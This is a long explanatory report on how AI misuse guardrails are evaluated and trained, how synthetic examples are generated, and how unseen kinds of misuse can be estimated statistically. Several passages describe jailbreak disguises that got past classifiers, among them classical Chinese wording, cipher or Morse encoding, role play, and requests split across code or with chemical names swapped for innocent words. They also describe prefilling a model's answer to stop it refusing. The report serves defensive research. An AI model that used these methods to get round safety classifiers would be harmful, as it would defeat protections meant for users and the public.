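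The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised systems because several of them were built to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful topics. The researchers argue that a deployed filter has to handle both. That argument is reasonable for an operator who plans to use only one filter, but it doesn't show that a guardrail trained on harmful topics would do badly on them.

Among newer systems, general models no longer do better on plainly worded requests. Waibl and colleagues, continuing the same project, tested 33 systems and found no significant difference in recall on these requests between the specialised Qwen3Guard-8B (94.9%) and the best general model (93.5%). The specialised systems were typically about five times faster.

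General models did better than specialised detectors on disguised requests, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. On harmless requests in a jailbreak format, the median false positive rate was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for specialised detectors. The detector with the highest recall caught 95.3% of the disguised attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. The only specialised systems Waibl and colleagues tested in this part were dedicated attack detectors, so the result doesn't show how Qwen3Guard or WildGuard would have done.

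General models also have blind spots, because knowing a lot about harm doesn't help a monitor that can't read the input. One way of obscuring a request's text defeated nearly every system, and the median general model caught only 10% of the requests that used it. In the Gemini study, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, while Flash missed 6%.

Accuracy also depends on the instruction given to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% of Waibl and colleagues' plain prompts correctly with a one-line instruction and 84.5% with a longer one. GPT-5.2 did better with the one-line instruction (93.9%) than with the longer instruction without a list of harms (86.1%). Some apparent misses may result from a different definition of harm rather than a failure to understand the request. An operator would have to test its own policy on the model it plans to use.

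A specialised classifier can also beat general models on the kind of data it trained on. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces of agent sessions, while Kimi K3, a general model with written instructions, caught 72.7%. On isolated requests, which were unlike the probe's training data, the general models they tested did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

Operators can combine the two by running a cheap classifier on every input and sending only the uncertain ones to a general model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. This depends on the classifier being uncertain when it is wrong. Pham and colleagues found that every public guardrail they tested was badly calibrated on at least one unfamiliar format, with an average gap of more than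 30 points between its confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is confident that an unfamiliar attack is harmless, the general model never receives it.

### When guardrails catch what the examples omit

A guardrail has a good chance of catching an omitted harm if the request is plainly worded and either sounds harmful or resembles harms in the training data. Results on the withheld topics and on Waibl and colleagues' new prompts support this. Broad training improves the chance further, because the model may have learned about the harm elsewhere. The chance is much lower if the request resembles legitimate work, as many of Young's prompts do, or breaks a rule that its wording doesn't reveal, as with copyright.

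Guardrails perform less predictably when their examples cover a harm but not the form it takes. The probe that uses the highest-scoring window handled long inputs well without any long examples, while the one that averages over all tokens failed almost completely. An operator can't infer performance on long inputs from a guardrail's score on short prompts, so it has to test each important form separately, with both harmless and harmful inputs.

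The invented service shows why it matters which kind of gap the seeds leave. Its guardrail catches 2,400 of the 6,000 attempts that the seeds don't cover. Suppose 2,000 of these are new harms in plain wording, of which it catches 1,400 (70%), and the other 4,000 are familiar harms in unfamiliar forms, of which it catches 1,000 (25%). If new seeds raised recall on the new harms to 95%, the guardrail would catch 500 more attempts a month. If the staff instead rewrote their existing seeds in the missing forms and raised recall on those forms to 60%, it would catch 1,400 more, and overall recall would rise from 78.5% to 85.5%.

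## Can generated variations make up for few examples?

A language model can turn forty seeds into thousands of training examples in a few hours. Training on these can greatly improve a guardrail's recall on the kinds of misuse the seeds illustrate. It helps much less with kinds nobody thought to include, which account for 3,600 of the invented service's 4,300 misses each month.

### How a model expands a few examples

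*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes Sangfor's full process. For each new threat, the company's security staff collect at least 30 examples and write a description of how the threat works and what counts as part of it. Their description of gambling covers coaching people to bet or cheat, but excludes research, regulation and warnings about gambling, even when these use the same vocabulary.

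If the threat is a new disguise, a language model works out rewriting rules from the examples. Sangfor, for instance, encountered harmful requests disguised in classical Chinese. One rule replaced modern wording with archaic wording, another replaced sensitive terms with metaphors and allusions, and another added a pretext such as writing a historical novel. The system then applied combinations of these rules to plain requests from a pool that staff had already labelled, with more than 50,000 harmful requests in ten categories and more than 50,000 harmless ones. Rewritten requests keep their labels, but the system discards any that now read as genuine questions about history or literature.

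The 30 examples therefore supply only ways to disguise the harms, which come from the pool. A team with only forty seed examples could use the same rules, but it would get the five kinds of harm already in its seeds, in new wording.

If the harm is new, the pool has nothing suitable to rewrite, so the model instead imitates the 30 examples and varies the topic within the category, for example from Texas hold'em to baccarat.

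Half of the generated items are harmless, and many of them are near-matches, acceptable requests that closely resemble harmful ones. One harmful item is a question about which betting system is more scientific for a dice game, and one near-match is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Without near-matches, a guardrail could do well in training by flagging every mention of betting or money. For a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, most of the harmless items are ordinary requests in the same disguise, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to flag the disguise itself.

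Models sometimes write a harmless request when the prompt calls for a harmful one, or the reverse. Sangfor's system checks each label against the boundary the staff wrote and sends examples that fail back for rewriting. A general instruction to judge harmfulness works badly because a betting guide and a warning about betting share almost all their words.

Finally, the system runs the current guardrail eight times on every item. It keeps every item that the guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and some of the easy ones. For gambling, the choice of items mattered more than their number. Training on 2,740 selected items gave an F1 (the combined measure of recall and precision) of 98.6, compared with 97.3 for all 4,000 and 90.1 for the difficult items alone.

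### One example of each jailbreak

An early test of this approach produced very large improvements. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark of six jailbreak strategies. They gave each defence one successful example of every strategy. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote 1,000 variants of it aimed at other harmful requests. The best defence used these variants to train Llama Guard 2, a guardrail that screened requests to three models.

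After training, attacks using the same six strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and attacks using altered versions of them succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The guardrail refused only slightly more harmless requests, but this part of the test was probably easier because the harmless training examples and test requests both came from WildChat.

Much of the guardrail's improvement came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained it on only the single examples, repeated to match the size of the training set with variants, about 12% of attacks in the two tests combined succeeded. With 1,000 variants per strategy, 1.3% succeeded. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and a better model did not always help.

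However, the altered attacks closely resembled the ones in training. One strategy encoded the request, using a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes in the training example and Morse code in the altered version. Another hid the request in an unfinished table or program in training and in an unfinished paragraph in the altered version. Peng and colleagues did not withhold a whole strategy from training and test on it, so the 15-fold reduction is not evidence about a seventh, unrelated strategy.

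Every harmful request in RapidResponseBench came from the repetitive AdvBench set. The benchmark therefore measures how well a guardrail catches new ways of disguising requests for harms that its developers have probably already covered.

The benchmark also assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak once it has happened, which is the hardest part. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that responding quickly may not be enough if a single harmful answer could cause great damage. They distinguish their method, which imitates known attacks, from automated red-teaming, which tries to find new ones.

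### Starting from written categories

A team can also generate training data without handwritten examples. Anthropic's method in *Constitutional Classifiers* starts from a written list of harmful and harmless categories. In one version, which covered chemical weapons, the harmful categories included obtaining restricted chemicals and evading export controls, and the harmless ones included the chemistry of cooking and the safe storage of household products.

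Anthropic had a model without safety training write requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Anthropic then varied them using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. The company warns that this data needs careful filtering, because even a model without safety training sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and training on poor-quality attacks may make a classifier worse.

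Anthropic trained one classifier to check requests and another to check responses, then tested them on jailbreak attempts that used disguises not found in the training data. With the classifiers, the system blocked more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. More training data and more types of variation both generally helped.

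As in RapidResponseBench, the attempts used new disguises for a known harm, since they all sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers' training data listed creating a phishing scam and planning a school shooting among the harmless categories, because Anthropic wanted these classifiers to block only chemical weapons. Generating more data from that list would make them better at letting phishing through. The design was sensible for a specialised filter, but it shows how much the list determines what the generated examples teach.

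The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept the method of generating data but changed what the classifiers read. Further testing had found two types of attack that got past the earlier system. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and had the model put it back together. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the response looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request.

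Anthropic dealt with both by having one classifier read the response together with the request. Its existing request classifier could do this without special training. So the earlier system failed partly because neither classifier saw the whole exchange, and more examples would not have fixed that.

The final version checks every exchange with a probe that needs little computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. It used about a fortieth as much computation as the first classifier that read whole exchanges. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of queries.

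The evidence for better protection is less clear than the evidence for lower cost. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. At the earlier rate, they would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. However, no single attack on the newer design got detailed answers to all eight test questions, while four attacks on the earlier design did.

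More generated data did not always help. When the researchers trained a probe on about a quarter of their examples, adding more made no difference. They suggest that data more representative of real traffic could improve the classifiers.

### Sangfor's guardrail in use

Most of these tests used attacks that researchers had built for the purpose. Sangfor's results are more informative about real use because the company drew its test sets mainly from a production guardrail's traffic. Staff wrote extra harmless cases where the traffic contained too few, and they kept the examples used for generation out of the tests.

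*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* follows six threats Sangfor added to its guardrail between April and June 2026. In each round, Sangfor started with at least 30 examples and generated about 4,000 items, usually split equally between Chinese and English and between harmful and harmless. It then trained the guardrail afresh on all the data it had kept so far. The table lists the guardrail's F1 on each threat, in the order Sangfor added them.

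| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
| Role play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

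The largest gain was on false claims about territory, such as a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing belongs to South Korea. F1 rose from 21.56 with the original guardrail to 98.98 with the new version. The test set had 2,034 harmful cases and 1,795 harmless ones. Given those counts, the scores imply that the original guardrail caught between 12% and 23% of the harmful cases, depending on how many false alarms it raised, and that the new version caught at least 98%.

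These texts contain no alarming words and are harmful only under a particular policy. Other guardrails also did badly on them. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, for example, scored 21.24, although its developers may never have meant it to enforce such a rule. As with copyright in the previous section, a guardrail needs examples when a text's wording doesn't reveal the harm. Here, a small number of real examples was enough to generate the rest.

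The guardrail also improved on attacks from outside Sangfor's own traffic, which the researchers based on methods that other teams had published for each of the three disguises. These sets contain only harmful cases, so precision is 100% and recall can be calculated from F1. Training a version of the guardrail on each disguise raised recall from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 96% for role play and from 56% to 86% for mathematical disguises. Scores on six general safety tests hardly fell, and some rose slightly.

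The "before" scores may exaggerate how bad the original guardrail was. The researchers describe the harmful test cases as ones it let through and the harmless ones as traffic it wrongly flagged. Any guardrail would look terrible on a test made only of its own past failures. The selection can't have been that strict, because the original version caught 97% of the harmful role-play cases. It probably lowered some of the "before" scores, but it doesn't explain the high scores afterwards.

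The test sets also contain only the harmful messages that someone recognised. A gambling request too subtle for either the guardrail or the staff to detect would be missing from both the examples and the test.

Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas adding a threat by hand had taken 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of the 15 threats Sangfor needed to add. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language (one with little training text), which staff took over after the system failed on it twice.

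The researchers attribute this failure to the models that write the examples, which are weak in such languages. This limitation is serious because generation may help least in languages that no one on a team speaks, where handwritten examples are also likely to be scarce.

With so few threats, 14 successes out of 15 is consistent with a long-run success rate from about 70% to 99%. The rate also covers only threats that somebody had found. If another 20 had passed through the guardrail unnoticed during those two months, Sangfor would still have reported 14 out of 15.

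### Named and unnamed kinds of misuse

Sangfor added generated examples one threat at a time, and the examples of one threat helped a little with others. For the five threats added after the first, all the earlier rounds together raised F1 by an average of 7 points, and the round devoted to the threat itself then raised it by an average of 36. Even similar threats gained little from each other. Training on false claims about territory barely changed the score on dangerous safety advice, which went from 71.3 to 70.0, though both are misinformation in ordinary language.

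Six threats are a small sample, and the spillover was not always negligible. The score on mathematical disguises rose by almost 11 points before Sangfor generated any examples of them. But it was still only 68.67 after five rounds on other threats, and it reached 97.00 after the sixth round, which targeted these disguises.

Generating training data for a threat doesn't help if nothing prompts the system to use it. The same experiment tested AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when a detector flags incoming prompts as unusual. Sangfor's system had generated suitable examples for all six threats, but the detector reacted to only four. AdaptiveGuard received the full batch of examples for those four and reached F1 scores between 86 and 95. The detector never reacted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because they look like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never trained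 on them and scored 18.8 and 70.1 respectively.

Sangfor gets the names of new threats from outside its generator. Staff find new disguises in customer feedback, red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. Customers report many of the new harms, for example when a bank notices gambling requests getting through. Sangfor also searches automatically for traffic unlike its training data, but people decide whether the results amount to a new threat.

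A team could ask a language model to invent kinds of harm, since the model has probably read about far more of them than any security team. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this in *HarmAug*. They showed a model randomly chosen harmful requests from an existing dataset and asked for a new one, telling it to be creative and not to copy. To stop the model from refusing, they wrote the first words of its answer. They collected 100,000 requests this way, had other models write responses, and used a larger guardrail, Llama Guard 3, to label the results.

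Adding this data to the existing training set raised a small guardrail's average F1 on four public tests from 72.7 to 73.6. The area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on the threshold, rose more, from 79.6 to 83.6. On a test set from OpenAI, this area rose from 78.7 to 87.9, but on the test set from the same source as the original training data, it fell from 83.4 to 82.7.

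So open-ended generation can help with misuse that the original examples covered poorly. The guardrail ranked requests from unfamiliar sources more accurately, and an operator could use some of that improvement to raise recall by adjusting the threshold. But the gains are modest for 100,000 items, while Sangfor gained 74 points on one threat with about 4,000. The two studies used different models and tests, and a guardrail that already has a large training set has less to gain. Still, the results suggest that a few thousand examples of a known gap help more than a much larger number of general ones.

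Labelling is another limit on open-ended generation. If Llama Guard 3 doesn't recognise some kind of misuse, it will label generated examples of that kind harmless, and the small guardrail will learn to let them through. Sangfor avoids this by giving the model that checks labels a boundary written for the specific threat, but someone has to identify the threat first.

A team can still ask a model for a list of harms. The model may well suggest some that the staff had missed, and they can then generate examples of those. But the team can't tell from the list which of these harms real users attempt, or which others are missing from it.

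On the invented service, the seeds cover 14,000 of the month's 20,000 attempts, and the guardrail catches 95% of those. If the staff generated thousands of variations on the same five kinds of harm and raised this to 99%, the guardrail would catch 560 more attempts a month. Even perfect recall on the five kinds would bring overall recall only to 82% if recall on everything else stayed at 40%.

Now suppose a customer reports a disguise used in 1,600 of the omitted attempts, and the guardrail catches 25% of those. If the staff collect 30 examples, expand them and raise recall on that disguise to 95%, the guardrail would catch 1,120 more attempts. That is twice the gain from the extra variations, but it depends on a customer reporting the disguise.

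### Whether a model can produce a realistic mix

A team that has named every kind of misuse it cares about may also want the generated examples to match how often each kind occurs. Language models are bad at this. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of its answers. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time.

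They measured the error by total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for the model that always answered A. Eight prompts asked for one answer at a time, and some of these warned the model about its bias. Across five tasks, their average distance was between 0.43 and 0.52. When the researchers asked for the probabilities, or for a long list of answers in a single response, the distance was 0.03.

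Training models to follow instructions appears to make the problem worse. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the instruction-tuned version was further from the targets than the version without that training. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, does little to help because the model already gives one answer such a high probability.

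Jang and colleagues mentioned synthetic training data as a possible concern but did not test it. The problem would clearly matter if a team relied on the model to produce the right proportions. Suppose half of the fraud attempts on the invented service are phishing, 30% are investment scams and 20% are fake rental listings. The operator gives a model these proportions and asks it 1,000 times for one fraudulent request. When GPT-4o had a 50/30/20 target for three answers, it gave the first one 98% of the time. If it did the same here, about 980 of the requests would be phishing, rather than 500.

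An operator can avoid this by choosing the kind of request with an ordinary random number generator and asking the model only to write it. The methods for generating misuse already get their variety largely from outside the model. Peng and colleagues spread their variants evenly over different harmful requests, and Sangfor's system applies randomly chosen rules to requests from a large pool.

Peng and colleagues' experiment also partly tests whether generated misuse collapses in the same way. The 1,000 variants cut the success rate from 12% to 1.3%. If they had all been nearly identical to the original, they should have worked no better than repeating it. The extreme failure that Jang and colleagues found therefore doesn't fully carry over to this kind of generation, though the variants could still have been much less diverse than real attacks.

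Some of the problem probably remains within each kind. A model that writes 500 phishing requests from the same instruction may keep choosing the same bank, tone and length. Jang and colleagues found that rewording the instruction increased the variety of answers on five open-ended survey tasks. The increase was equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Changing only details such as spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A team generating examples should therefore vary the wording of its instructions as well as the topics, or ask for many examples in one response.

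A skewed mix does the most harm in a test set. Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of phishing and 50% of other fraud. It would catch 98% of the requests in a generated test with 980 phishing requests and 20 others, but only 74.5% of the service's real fraud attempts, half of which are not phishing.

A model may not be able to describe the mix of misuse a service receives accurately enough to build a test from it. Models describe distributions better than they sample from them, but in most of the accurate descriptions, the prompt had already stated the target. When Jang and colleagues asked for the distribution of American answers to survey questions without stating it, the average distance from the real results was 0.22. That was less than half the error of simulating respondents one by one, but still large, and training data contains far more about American public opinion than about what people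 attempt on a particular chat service. The researchers also warn that a description can be no better than the model's existing knowledge, and that nobody can check it for a new population without real data.

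## How can the kinds of misuse nobody has listed be estimated?

A random sample of real misuse attempts, unlike a list written by staff or a language model, contains some information about the kinds of misuse it leaves out. If many kinds appear in the sample only once, it has probably missed many others. If nearly every kind appears several times, it has probably picked up most of the common ones.

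Biologists faced this problem first, in the early 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another trip might find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts this and separates three questions that are often confused. For misuse, they are how likely the next attempt is to be of a new kind, how many new kinds the next few hundred attempts will bring, and how many kinds exist in total. The first is the easiest to estimate, and it is the one an operator mostly needs to answer, because recall depends on the share of misuse that is unfamiliar, not on the number of unfamiliar kinds.

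### The share of misuse that belongs to unseen kinds

Suppose reviewers at the invented service read randomly chosen conversations until they have found 200 attempts at misuse. They sort these into 60 narrow kinds, such as fake rental listings rather than fraud in general. 24 kinds appear once and 10 appear twice. The other 26 account for the remaining 156 attempts.

The missing mass is the share of all misuse that belongs to kinds not yet in the sample. To estimate it, take one attempt out of the sample and pretend that it is the next to arrive. It would be new to the reviewers only if no other attempt in the sample were of the same kind, which is true of exactly the 24 attempts whose kind appears once. So the chance that an attempt is new is about 24/200, or 12%. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If n is the sample size and f₁ the number of kinds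 seen once, the Good-Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

If a kind makes up a share p of misuse, a random sample of n attempts misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The sample contains that kind exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The second sum is slightly larger, so f₁/n overestimates the missing mass on average, but by no more than 1/n, which is half a percentage point here. This requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are.

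On the invented service, about 2,400 of the month's 20,000 attempts therefore belong to kinds that the reviewers haven't seen. If the guardrail catches 90% of the attempts of the 60 known kinds, its overall recall is between 79%, if it misses all the others, and 91%, if it catches them all.

### How accurate the estimate is

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate. With f₂ for the number of kinds seen twice, it is approximately

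(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

For the 200 attempts, this is (0.1 + 0.106)/200, or about 0.001, and its square root is 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normal, the missing mass is probably between 6% and 18%. Even for the least favourable mix of kinds, the typical error with 200 attempts would be only about 5.6 points.

A strict guarantee is much weaker. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the Good-Turing estimate to study why language models invent facts, and they give a bound that holds for any mix of kinds and any sample size. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

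1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

With 200 attempts and δ = 5%, this comes to 36 points, so the guarantee rules out only a missing mass above 48%. Reducing that margin to five points would take more than 10,000 attempts. The range of 6% to 18% is good enough for deciding whether to look for more kinds of misuse, but an operator should present it as an approximation.

Small samples are a bigger problem because the estimate depends on a handful of cases. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once, so the estimated missing mass was 3/15, or 20%. The true value was 21%, but the estimate would have been 27% if one more meaning had appeared once, or 13% if one fewer had. They propose pulling unstable estimates toward 50%,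 which reduced the largest errors in many of their experiments. That may help a team with 15 cases, though the team would usually gain more from finding more cases.

Clustered attempts can also ruin the estimate. Eriksson points out that someone catching butterflies will often find several of one species in the same place, so it is more plausible to treat the days of an expedition as independent than the individual butterflies. Attempts from the same chat account can cluster in the same way. Suppose the reviewers draw 20 accounts at random and take ten attempts from each, and each account has tried only one kind of misuse, which no other account has tried. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0%, even though every account added a new kind. Eriksson treats each group as one draw and ignores repeats within it. All 20 kinds then appear in exactly one account, and the estimate becomes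 one new kind for each further account.

### How many kinds there are

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the smallest plausible number of unseen kinds. Suppose a kind appears λ times on average in samples of this size. It then appears zero times with probability of about e^(−λ), once with probability λe^(−λ), and twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Let f₀ be the number of unseen kinds. Adding these probabilities over all kinds gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that f₁² can't exceed 2 × f₀ × f₂ for those expected values. Therefore

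f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

In the example, f₀ is at least 24²/20, or about 29, so there are at least 89 kinds in total. Chance affects this figure a lot. If the reviewers had happened to see 7 kinds twice instead of 10, the estimate would have been 101, and with 13 it would have been 82.

The bound would be close to the true number if all kinds were about equally common. Real misuse almost certainly includes some very rare kinds, so the true number could be far higher. The 2,400 unfamiliar attempts might belong to 29 kinds with about 83 attempts each, or to 2,400 kinds with one attempt each, and a sample of 200 is too small to show which. An operator's staff could write seeds for 29 missing kinds in a few days, but they could never write them for 2,400 and would have to rely on a guardrail that generalises.

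Predicting the near future is easier. If the reviewers collect a further t × n attempts, a formula by Good and Toulmin puts the expected number of new kinds at

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

where f₃ is the number of kinds seen three times, and so on. For 20 more attempts, t is 0.1 and the formula gives 2.4 − 0.1, or about 2.3 new kinds. The formula works well only until the new sample is as large as the old one. For 2,000 more attempts, t is 10, the first two terms are 240 and −1,000, and every kind that happened to appear three times adds another 1,000.

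### Why handwritten seeds don't fit the formulas

The number of times a kind of misuse appears in a handwritten set depends on what the writers chose to include, whereas in a random sample it depends on how often people attempt it. If the operator's 40 seeds include eight for each of the five kinds of harm, no kind appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing formula gives a missing mass of 0%. If the same staff had instead written one seed for each of 40 kinds, the formula would give 100%, the worst possible result, even though that set covers far more misuse.

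Published collections have the same flaw. The formula would give 0% for SORRY-Bench, which has ten prompts per topic. It would give close to 100% for the operations in Anthropic's report if each counted as its own kind, because Anthropic picked notable and novel ones. Removing duplicates is usually good practice, but it also destroys the counts the formula needs.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, found this problem in public lists of software bugs. Reporting a bug takes effort, so people file most bugs once, however many users run into them. The paper proposes f₁/n as an estimate of the chance that a user of newly released software will run into a bug nobody saw in testing. Here n is the number of times test users ran into any bug, and f₁ is the number of bugs that appeared once. Public lists don't record how many users ran into each bug,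 so the researchers had to test the estimate on simulated data.

f₁/n, which they describe as an upper bound, is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. With 100 encounters, it was too low in 11% of samples. An operator that wants a cautious estimate of its missing mass should therefore use about 18%, the top of the range, rather than 12%, the middle.

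Marcel Böhme had already applied the same estimate to fuzzing in 2018. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme treats each bug as a species and uses the estimate to decide when to stop. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the result then depends on the fuzzer's inputs and not on what users do. In automated red-teaming, the result likewise depends on the attack generator. If only 1% of the generator's recent attacks were of a kind seen once, running it longer will probably turn up little that is new. But that may be only because the generator keeps repeating itself, as GPT-4o did when Jang and colleagues asked it for random numbers.

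The estimate also treats every attempt as equally harmful. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas leave a version weighted by severity to future work. A natural version, based on the earlier reasoning about removing one attempt from the sample, would divide the harm of the attempts whose kind appears once by the harm of all attempts in the sample. If serious attempts make up 2% of misuse, as in the earlier example, the 200 attempts would include about four. With a weight of 100 for each serious attempt and 1 for each of the rest, the total harm is 596. The missing share of harm is 4% if none of the four serious attempts is the only one of its kind, 21% if one is, and 70% if all four are. A sample of 200 is therefore far too small to estimate how much serious harm comes from unfamiliar kinds of misuse, though it is big enough to estimate how much misuse is unfamiliar.

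### Two red teams and their overlap

A team without a random sample can instead use capture-recapture. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch have marks. Two red teams can do something similar by listing kinds of misuse separately and then checking how many appear on both lists.

Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of misuse that get past the guardrail, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the kinds that exist, and that came to 30 kinds, there must be 100 in total. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ kinds and share m, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

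N = n₁ × n₂/m

The two teams found 58 different kinds between them, so about 42 remain. With small numbers, this formula tends to give too high a total, and Chapman's version corrects for that:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

This gives 41 × 31/13 − 1, or about 97. The usual 95% interval around it is wide, from about 65 to 129.

Both formulas assume that a kind of misuse on one team's list is no more likely than any other kind to be on the other team's list. This assumption fails when the teams think alike. If they have read the same papers and browsed the same jailbreak forums, their lists might share 20 kinds instead of 12, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would fall from 100 to 60 even though the actual number of kinds had not changed.

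The estimate can be too low even if the teams don't influence each other. Suppose there are 200 kinds, of which 80 come to mind easily and 120 hardly ever do. One team finds 36 easy kinds and 4 hard ones, and the other finds 27 easy and 3 hard. If they search independently, their lists should share about 36 × 27/80 + 4 × 3/120, or about 12 kinds. The lists again contain 40 and 30 kinds with 12 in common, so the estimate is again 100, half the true number. We would expect the same three counts if there were only 100 kinds, all equally easy to find.

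Teams that divide the work have the opposite problem. If one concentrates on fraud and the other on hacking, they might share only three finds, and the estimate would rise to 400. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers searched documents for citations by label and then by name. A citation needs only one of the two, so just 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, which made the estimated total too high.

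Thinking alike is probably the more common problem among red teams, since many practitioners rely on the same few example sets and taxonomies. An operator whose teams worked separately on the same task should therefore read the result as "probably at least 97 kinds".

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects a review has missed, and they can sometimes check their estimates. The same paper describes two experiments in which professionals inspected four documents after researchers had put 15 to 29 known defects back into each. In a 2015 USENIX column, Geer suggests using the method to estimate how many security flaws remain undiscovered. The column quotes researchers who had to use simulations to study the method's errors, because they couldn't control how likely real reviewers were to notice each fault. A guardrail team can't control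 this either, and it has no complete list of misuse to compare its estimate with.

Capture-recapture also doesn't estimate how much of the misuse the missed kinds account for. The 42 kinds that neither red team found could make up 1% of attempts or 40%. The random sample can provide an estimate of that share. If 150 of the 200 sampled attempts belong to kinds on the teams' combined list, the list covers about 75% of misuse, give or take six points. This method works even if the teams think exactly alike.

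### Counting the agent actions that no log recorded

The best recent test of capture-recapture comes from a different problem in AI safety. Companies review an AI agent's actions by reading its logs, but logs lose records, for example when a program that forwards them crashes. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether the overlap between several incomplete logs can be used to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them.

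In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro shut down and restarted the relays that carried the log records. Theodoro had three sources of evidence: the programs' own records of their calls, the access logs of the servers that received them, and the final state of the system, such as changed files and sent messages. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the three sources. Theodoro combined the two kinds of log into one list, used the final state as the second, and applied the Lincoln-Petersen formula with a wider interval than usual.

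The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or ran low on battery. If those runs are counted as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it. In 223 of the 277 runs, the estimate was closer to the true number than a count based on gaps in the records' numbering.

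Without the final state, the interval from the two kinds of log contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The relays failed together, so both logs lost many of the same actions, just as two red teams with the same blind spots would miss many of the same kinds of misuse.

Theodoro lists six conditions for trusting such an estimate. One is that no reliable counter numbers every action, because the operator could then read the total. The table lists the other five, one of them split into two rows, and shows how often the interval contained the true value when each condition failed. Most of the failures come from separate experiments with simulated losses, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The last column applies each condition to lists of misuse.

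| Condition | Intervals containing the truth when it failed | Equivalent for lists of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the same action match exactly | 89% in one setting, 40% in another | The teams agree on which finds are the same kind |
| At least two logs record every route an action can take | 76% | At least two teams search every language and format |
| A log does not lose whole batches of actions | 47% | No team skips a whole area of harm |
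| One source differs in nature from the others | 4% | One list comes from real traffic instead of a red team |
| That source is as likely to show what the others missed as what they found | 19% | Kinds that the red teams missed are as likely to appear in the traffic sample as those they found |
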